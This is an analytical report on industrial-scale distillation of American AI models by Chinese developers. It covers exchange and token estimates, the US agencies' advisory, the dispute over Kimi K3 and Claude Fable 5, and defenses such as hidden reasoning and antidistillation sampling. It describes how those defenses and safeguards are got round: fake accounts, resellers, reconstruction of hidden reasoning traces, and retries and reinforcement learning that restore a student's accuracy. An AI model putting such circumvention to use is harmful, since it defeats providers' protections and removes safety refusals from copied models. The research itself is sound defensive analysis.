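Anthropic counts exchanges, whereas developers measure training data in tokens. Epoch AI made a rough conversion for MiniMax by multiplying "at least 10 million" exchanges by 10,000 tokens each:

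$$10^7 \times 10^4 = 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

That is 100 billion tokens, 25 times the 4 billion DeepSeek used to distill R1. Anthropic actually reported over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, so reaching 100 billion tokens would take only about 7,700 per exchange.

The figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange comes from Lambert, who assumed a range of 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he considered a set ten times as large quite reasonable.

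Neither estimate is based on measured lengths, and the true average could differ greatly between companies. A reply that only grades an answer may have a few words, while a reasoning trace may have thousands.

Agents add a further complication, because an agent's software usually sends the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose that an agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 50,000. Together they contain

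$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 1{,}275{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

or 25,500 per exchange, close to the top of Lambert's range. But the session contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text, which is 1,000 per exchange. If all of MiniMax's exchanges were like this, its 13 million would contain 13 billion distinct tokens. That is far less than 100 billion but still three times the size of DeepSeek's set.

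Many exchanges also never become training examples. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. Zhipu's campaign seems to have worked this way. Anthropic attributed to the company more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, most of which cleaned up material that Zhipu had already distilled.

At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base. Alibaba probably didn't fine-tune Qwen on that much text from Claude. More likely, the exchanges contained a lot of repeated text, or much of the traffic was engineering work, filtering and grading. The companies could therefore have collected more than enough text for a fine-tuning set, but the size of their actual sets can't be determined from this estimate.

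The counts can also be too low. Anthropic says SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, which would not show up in a count of requests sent by SenseTime. It also accuses MiniMax of secretly setting up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, to record how customers use them. Anthropic infers that purpose from the hidden ownership and the lack of Chinese models, including MiniMax's own.

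### Whether the data made the models better

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the company that collected them benefited. In Interconnects, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February disclosure to have a negligible effect on its next model. That seems right for a large model with many skills, though the s1 experiment showed that even a smaller dataset can be enough to teach a strong base model one particular skill it lacks. DeepSeek already had a good reasoning model of its own, so it had less to gain from examples of ordinary reasoning.

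Lambert expects distilled data to help most when a developer moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. He thinks distillation is becoming less important in domains where followers already have good training methods.

The companies' behavior is some evidence against him. Several kept collecting outputs after Anthropic exposed or banned their accounts, and Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group of accounts when it lost the first. They presumably found the outputs useful for something. But access through resellers may have been cheap enough that even a small benefit justified it, and some of the traffic was for work unrelated to training on Claude's outputs.

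The timing of China's progress doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP estimates from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index that the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. US agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, so most of the catching up came before the period they describe. The gap then widened during the campaigns, though it might have widened more without them, especially if American developers were speeding up. SCSP warns that gains from distillation can't be separated from those of China's own engineering by looking at convergence in scores.

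### The American agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies also said that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

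In the advisory, the agencies list versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok alongside Claude as sources, and say that the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" from US models. They say, for instance, that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's software engineering and customer service. They also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5, which Lambert and others dispute.

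The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of the companies' work. This evidence is weak, because a company can collect outputs on a large scale and still depend mainly on its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Companies that mainly copied would have less need to experiment.

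Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong or at least confused. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and they correctly state that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29, 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. By then R1 had been out for eight months and the agencies' own window had closed. The list also includes GPT-5, which came out that August. Even the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, a month after R1.

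DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several later versions of V3, so the agencies may have grouped these with the originals. That would explain most of the list, though not how DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

Of the models on the list, the original R1 could have learned only from those in the GPT-4 family, which don't write long reasoning traces. The list omits OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning many people suspected DeepSeek of copying. The advisory therefore adds little to the case that DeepSeek built the original R1 on stolen reasoning. Its errors suggest that readers should check its details before accepting them, but they don't refute the allegations about later models.

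### China's reply and the documents Reuters found

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI progress to technological self-reliance and called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry addressed none of the allegations about particular companies, and that the companies had not publicly rebutted them either.

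Chinese commentators had responded to the June accusation mainly by defending distillation itself. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The technique is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

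Chinese officials took a similar position in private, at talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported this in November, in an investigation that AsiaOne carried under the title *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

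For that investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These are valuable evidence because they come from Chinese developers and officials, not from American companies' logs. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

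The documents confirm that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones and sometimes write about it openly. But the projects Reuters describes are far smaller or more limited than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and they don't confirm its claims about fake accounts and forwarded customer requests. Developers also didn't always use outputs from the newest models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when the paper came out.

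The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distill American models. The documents are consistent with the US agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, but they aren't evidence that Beijing ordered them.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers who had copied o1's answers worried that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

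### Capabilities without safeguards

Copying may also spread dangerous abilities that the copier never sought. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It says this happens because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. It gives no scores or experimental details, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

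The models distilled from R1 make it plausible that copied reasoning carries over to other subjects, within limits. Their distillation data was mostly mathematics and code, but the larger models also did well in science, apparently because they already had enough scientific knowledge. Copied reasoning would probably be most dangerous in a large model that already had extensive knowledge of biology or computer security.

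Anthropic says its safeguards do not pass to a student model trained on Claude's replies. Some of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block dangerous ones, and the student gets no copy of them. Claude also refuses some requests itself, but the student can learn to do that only from examples of refusals. A company that collects coding sessions and discards unhelpful replies would have few such examples, even if it did not intend to build a dangerous model.

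A follower can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to prepare censored answers suggests that it was willing to work on restricting its models on subjects the Chinese government cares about. This is not evidence that followers work as hard to prevent biological or cyber misuse. If they release their models' weights, users can run the models without outside classifiers and train the refusals away.

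Military users are among those who could benefit. Reuters earlier reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The lag between leader and follower also matters for safety. With the toy model's starting values, a follower matches a leader's model five months after its public release. If the follower adds no safeguards, governments and companies have those five months to prepare for a model that has the same abilities and will help anyone.

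## Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on about a third of the tests Moonshot published. Six days later, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. Given the dates, Moonshot had time for some late fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, but not to build K3 on them. K3's size and Moonshot's own training explain its performance better than distillation from Fable 5 does. If K3 did benefit from Claude, the benefit probably came mainly from Anthropic's older Opus models.

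### How Moonshot built K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). Most of these belong to 896 "experts", small networks inside the model. K3 uses only 16 experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active per token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

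Moonshot also reduced the computation needed to process long texts. In a standard design, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. K3 does this in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, credits these and other changes to the design and training data with making K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, the previous generation. If that is right, K3 needed about 40% of the compute that K2's recipe would have taken to reach the same level.

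After pretraining, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist models, one for each combination of three areas (general tasks, agents and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then merged the nine into a single model by on-policy distillation, according to Diogenes, who summarizes the report in *Kimi K3*. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot built all nine specialists itself and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run software) for training and testing.

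Moonshot describes K3 as a product of distillation, but from its own models. Claude's text could still have entered the training data earlier, most easily during fine-tuning. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot published the weights, some code and its method of collecting data, but not the data itself, so outsiders can't search it for Claude's answers.

### Where K3 led

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores for K3 and Fable 5 on 41 tests. K3 scored higher on 15 and Fable 5 on 24. On the other two, K3 matched or beat Fable 5 only when neither model could use tools. The table shows some of these scores, in percent, along with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable generally available model.

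| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 56.0 | 63.0 | 57.9 |
| CritPt (physics research) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
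| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 55.7 |

Anthropic's safeguards probably account for part of K3's lead on some tests. Anthropic said at launch that when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Moonshot's evaluation, this happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, the coding test where K3 had its largest lead over Fable 5. Opus 4.8 alone did better on that test than Fable 5 with its fallbacks. Fable 5 also fell back to Opus 4.8 on 40% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, another test that K3 won.

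K3's success in web design is harder to explain away. Within hours of its launch, it took first place on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages without knowing which model made them.

Moonshot also chose which tests to publish. The commentator scaling01 noted that the 35 tests in its launch post included none on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and hardly any serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's preliminary results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

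According to SCSP, K3 scores 158 and Fable 5 scores 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on a wider range of tests. Only R1, in January 2025, had come closer to the leading American model. Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the difference.

### Two kinds of lag

A gap of five points can correspond to two different time lags. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability, which is how the toy model defines lag. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If both improve steadily and the gap is $G$, then

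$$L_{\text{backward}} = \frac{G}{g_{\text{leader}}}, \qquad L_{\text{forward}} = \frac{G}{g_{\text{follower}}}$$

where each $g$ is a developer's progress in points a month. At scaling01's rates of 18.1 points a year for Anthropic (without Mythos Preview) and 13.8 for Moonshot, five points would be 3.3 months of progress for Anthropic but 4.3 months for Moonshot.

Comparing K3 with actual releases gives a somewhat longer backward-looking lag. Using preliminary scores of 155.5 for K3 and 160 for Fable 5, scaling01 placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. SCSP's scores for K3 and Fable 5 are both two to three points higher, which barely changes the gap between them but would shorten the lag if the OpenAI models' scores stayed the same.

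The choice of index matters more. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On that index, the same method puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. K3 had nearly caught up in the kind of work customers pay for but was still much further behind in mathematics.

The forward-looking lag is longest when the comparison includes Mythos Preview, which became available to selected partners on April 7. Scaling01 put it at 161 on the index. If Moonshot stays on its trend, it would match that score on about December 23, 8.6 months later. The 90% range is 7 to 10.6 months, which accounts for uncertainty in the trend but not for a change in Moonshot's pace.

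### The accusation and the replies

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation on July 22. He wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and, according to Quartz (2026), that it had acquired restricted Nvidia Blackwell servers in Thailand.

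Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation, which is used to make smaller and more efficient models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing it from other distillation could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

In the South China Morning Post, Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios had presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3.

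Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered the accusation sarcastically. He wrote that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Nathan Lambert also doubted the accusation because the releases were so close together.

Other AI researchers called the claims "political" and "reckless", according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). They objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. They also argued that copying a model's outputs is not intellectual property theft, because the outputs are not under copyright. That argument applies to US officials' use of the word "theft", but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers or broke Anthropic's terms to get them.

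### What the dates allow

Xian's dates leave out a brief first release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended it three days later. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
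| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access for all users |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
| July 16 | Moonshot launches K3 |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

SemiAnalysis found the July 16 launch date for K3 in both Moonshot's blog index and its announcement on X. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting Fable 5's outputs 37 days before the launch, not 15, although Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of those days. Moonshot probably didn't distill Mythos Preview before then, since Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill that model.

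Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). They appear to be from the same model it launched, because the model card repeats detailed results from the launch post, such as 90.4% on BrowseComp when K3 kept its full history in context. Moonshot could in principle have continued training K3 between the launch and the release of the weights.

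Three days in June would have been enough to collect a useful dataset. At its average rate for May to July, Moonshot could have gathered about 750,000 exchanges in that time, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. This assumes that Moonshot sent all its traffic to Fable 5 and that the new classifiers let it through. Opus 4.8 would have answered any requests that the classifiers recognized as distillation.

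Fine-tuning on that much text is also quick. Three passes through DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens with a model of K3's active size would take about

$$6 \times (104 \times 10^9) \times (12 \times 10^9) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 could do that in around three hours.

Pretraining is on another scale. Suppose that K3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as V3-Base did. That would take

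$$6 \times (104 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or about five months on the same chips. Finishing in 15 days would take nearly 22,000 of them, and finishing in 37 days almost 9,000. Even a company with that many chips couldn't have filled the run with Fable 5's text. At Moonshot's average rate and 10,000 tokens per exchange, 18 days of access would yield 45 billion tokens, 0.3% of the total.

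Even fine-tuning K3 on Fable 5's answers would have been awkward because of the order of Moonshot's later training stages. The nine specialists started from the fine-tuned model, so adding the answers during fine-tuning would have meant retraining all nine and merging them again. Adding them at the end would have been faster but might have damaged skills K3 had learned through reinforcement learning. Moonshot also had to test the finished model. One coding evaluation used tasks as they stood on July 9, so testing was probably under way in the last week before launch.

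Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in smaller ways in the time it had, such as grading K3's answers or writing tasks for the final rounds of reinforcement learning. Kratsios's statement, read literally, would be true even if Moonshot had done only that, so it doesn't show that K3 owed much of its ability to Fable 5.

### Fable or Opus

In September, the American agencies went further than Kratsios and wrote of "significant Claude Fable 5 data" in connection with K3. Anthropic's own report that month, however, describes the campaigns since February as aimed at Opus-class models. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, the great majority went to Opus. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and Zhipu is the only company it names as having targeted Fable.

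Anthropic made other serious accusations against Moonshot, but it did not accuse the company of extracting Fable 5, Anthropic's best model. It would have had every reason to say so if it had caught Moonshot doing this, so its silence is good evidence that it had seen no large campaign. This isn't proof, because Moonshot could have bought recorded conversations from resellers, and the government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks.

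Moonshot could also have obtained some Fable 5 data innocently. The model card describes running Fable 5 on several tests, including SWE-Marathon, where each attempt can produce a long record of an agent's work. A third party ran Fable 5 for one set of tests in the launch post, on speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Moonshot or its partners therefore had some of Fable 5's outputs even if nobody trained on them. An investigator who found those records on Moonshot's systems would still need to show that they were used in training.

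Opus is a more plausible teacher. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, and earlier Opus models had been available for longer, so Moonshot had time to use their answers before it trained its specialists. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot extracted Opus's reasoning to train Moonshot models, but doesn't say which ones.

If K3 was trained on Opus's outputs, it surpassed its teacher, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests in the launch post. The choice of tests may overstate K3's lead, but K3 also came within five points on the index of a model that Anthropic considers well above Opus. Imitating Opus alone probably wouldn't have taken Moonshot that far. Moonshot would have had to make up the difference through a better base model or more reinforcement learning, which is how a copier can pass its teacher under the weaker form of the cap.

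### Size, chips and copying

K3's base model is the best-supported explanation for its performance. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion parameters, which would make K3 almost twice as large. If that estimate is right, K3's win over Opus 4.8 is unsurprising and is little evidence of how well K3 is designed.

K3 may also need more tokens to reach an answer. Moonshot charges 30% as much per token as Anthropic does for Fable 5 ($3 against $10 per million input tokens, and $15 against $50 per million output tokens). But on Moonshot's own coding test, K3 cost 38% as much as Fable 5 and scored four points lower. If the mix of input and output was similar, K3 used about a quarter more tokens than Fable 5.

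Compute is part of the same explanation, because a larger model takes more of it to train. K3 uses about 2.8 times as much computation per token as V3 did. Moonshot's efficiency gains would have offset some of that increase, but the company still needed a lot of chips. If Kratsios is right about the Blackwell servers, and Moonshot had them in time for pretraining, they could explain more of K3's performance than two or three weeks of access to Fable 5.

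Public evidence about Moonshot's chips is limited. Moonshot ran some of its tests on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it was short of computing capacity. Neither fact shows which hardware Moonshot used to train K3.

How much K3 gained from copying Opus is unknown. Training K3 again without Claude's text would measure this, but only Moonshot could do that. Copying could not have supplied the 2.8-trillion-parameter base model or the software environments for reinforcement learning. Few followers could afford these, so K3 is weak evidence that copying would bring an ordinary follower equally close.

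### The leader's next models

K3 came close to the best model Anthropic sold, but Anthropic may have had a better one. In July, scaling01 guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training their next models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and were holding them back because the legal position on releases was unclear. If so, the real gap was larger than the gap between public models, as in the toy model.

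David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded to K3's success by warning that America could lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Among those rules, he included a proposed requirement that federal agencies approve models before release. Waiting for approval could help followers catch up with the models that leaders sell publicly. But rivals can't distill a model that stays in-house, so the wait wouldn't necessarily help them catch up with the best models leaders have.

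Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027, but if the trends on Epoch AI's index continue, Chinese models will never catch up. Developers can see what scores well on the Artificial Analysis tests and train for it, which may be one reason followers have risen faster on that index.

At 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would go from 158 to Fable 5's 163 by late November 2026, five and a half months after Fable 5 first came out. If Anthropic gained 18.1 points a year over the same period, it would be 6.6 points ahead by then. At 25 points a year, the pace that includes Mythos Preview, it would be nine points ahead.

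Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2026, the best open-weight Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, so K3's close result did not lead to a lasting tie. Determining whether the gap is now wider than five points would require comparing K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.2 on a broad index. A few wins on coding tests would not be enough, just as they were not for K3.

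## Hiding and altering a model's outputs

A provider can hide part of what its model writes, or alter the text so that it makes poor training data. So far, these defenses have hindered capable followers more than they have stopped them. A follower can recover much of the lost performance with reinforcement learning, and most changes that make a reply less useful for training a student model also make it less useful to paying customers.

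### Hiding the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Google still returned full traces when the s1 researchers collected them from Gemini. By 2026, however, the APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini all returned summaries, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

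Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning lose a way to check how it reached its answer. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that a summary can leave out key steps or include claims that the original reasoning didn't contain. Summaries do help users by being shorter, and they can also leave out passwords and access keys that a model has memorized and might repeat while reasoning.

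*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much a student model learns when it sees no reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on a 14-billion-parameter model's replies to 10,000 prompts. It scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when the replies included the working, but 31.4% when replies to mathematics problems gave only the final answer. Its coding score didn't fall, probably because a program already contains most of the reasoning behind it.

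The drop in mathematics probably overstates the protection. The student could already work through problems before this training, and copying bare answers may have taught it to skip the working. A follower could instead use the answers to grade the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with known answers. Also, few customers would pay for a mathematics model that gave only final answers.

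Summaries reveal more than bare answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that students learned a useful amount even from plain training on commercial models' summaries. Javaheri and colleagues reconstructed approximate traces from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the Claude and GPT reconstructions did about as well on hard mathematics problems as students trained on the full traces. There was no such comparison for Gemini. Researchers have also recovered some hidden traces outright.

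These results come from experiments with small student models, mid-range teacher models and mathematics problems, so they don't show how much the summaries of the best models reveal. But Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign.

### What reinforcement learning can repair

Most studies of these defenses test the student right after it finishes copying. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic did the same in its August 2026 risk report. The company scores its distillation defenses on cybersecurity evaluations (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A real follower would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning, and a defense that looked strong before that stage may make little difference after it.

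Javaheri and colleagues compared copying, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always raised accuracy more than copying alone, the reverse of what DeepSeek found with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Copying followed by reinforcement learning did best. Copying raised the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning depends on those occasional successes.

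A damaged copy can still be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose a defense halves a student's success rate on one type of problem, from 40% to 20%. In batches of 16 attempts, reinforcement learning will still have at least one success to reward 97% of the time, compared with nearly 100% before. The defense has more effect on problems the student can barely solve. If it cuts the success rate from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts falls from 28% to 15%.

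The published experiments mostly use school and competition mathematics that small models can already partly solve. They may therefore underestimate how well a defense would protect a leader's newest skills, which a follower's model can barely perform.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could also leave the reasoning visible but change it so that it is bad training data for other models, which researchers call antidistillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that most later work compares against. It changes how the teacher model picks each token, favoring tokens that still look plausible but would worsen a student model trained on them.

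The provider doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy student. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a set of problems, which is higher when the proxy does worse. Suppose that the teacher has written the text $c$ and must choose the next token. For each candidate $y$, the provider wants to know how the proxy's loss would change after one small training step, of size $\eta$, on that token:

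$$\Delta(y) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability that the proxy gives the token. If $\Delta(y)$ is positive, learning the token would make the proxy worse. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log \pi_T(y \mid c) + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

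The first term keeps the teacher's output close to what it would normally write at temperature $\tau$. The second pushes the output toward harmful tokens, with a strength $\lambda$ that the provider sets.

For example, suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30% at temperature 1, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for the second token and 0 for all others. The second token's probability rises to 54% and the first one's falls to 40%. The same push would raise a token from 0.01% to less than 0.03%, so the teacher would still almost never write a token that was very unlikely to begin with.

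Calculating $\Delta$ directly would be far too slow, because it requires a training step and a new test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once, in advance, the direction $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$ in which the proxy's loss rises fastest. They then make a second copy of the proxy and shift its parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task. The tokens to favor are those that the worse copy likes more than the original does:

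$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\theta + \epsilon g}(y \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

For small steps, $\hat\Delta$ is proportional to $\Delta$, and the provider can scale $\lambda$ to match. The shortcut requires only two runs of the proxy for each token the teacher writes.

The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a Llama model of similar size, so the defense had to work on a kind of model it wasn't tuned for. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left the student worse than before training on them. Raising the teacher's temperature instead had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

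Without any defense, the teacher model gets about 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A provider could hardly sell a model that a defense had made 20 points worse at these problems. Hartman and colleagues also found that the altered traces contained around 600 repeated tokens on average and that about 59% of a trace had no meaningful content.

### Students whose trainers adapt

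The original test also assumed a trainer who asks each question once and uses every reply unedited. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment with a slightly more careful trainer. Deleting the repetitive passages alone raised the student's score well above the one originally reported. When the trainer could also retry after wrong answers and send at least twice as many requests as there were questions, the student recovered almost completely at the defense's three weakest settings.

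Libon and colleagues argue that tests should allow for such retries because the defense makes honest users retry too. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, a user who needs the right answer must ask about 1.4 times on average. It makes little sense to assume that someone collecting training data would give up sooner. When retries were allowed, the student also recovered nearly all of its accuracy at the stronger settings.

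The student's trainer can get better results even without sending the teacher more requests. Allouah and colleagues had students give more weight to replies that seemed to help them and less to useless ones. On traces from the best defenses they tested, this raised accuracy by roughly half compared with students that weighted all replies equally. They also designed a faster defense, under which the teacher took 1.6 times as long as normal to answer, compared with 2.9 times under the leading alternative. Once the students adapted, the slower defense was not much more protective than the faster one.

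Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the student. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, at which the teacher lost 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy. The student's disadvantage nearly vanished after reinforcement learning at the first two strengths. It persisted at the third, but there the teacher was so inaccurate that the student had little to learn from it. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

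### Altering the reasoning afterwards

Several methods from 2026 do less harm to the teacher's performance because they change only the reasoning that users see, after the teacher has finished its answer. In the main experiments below, the teacher was again DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the students had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

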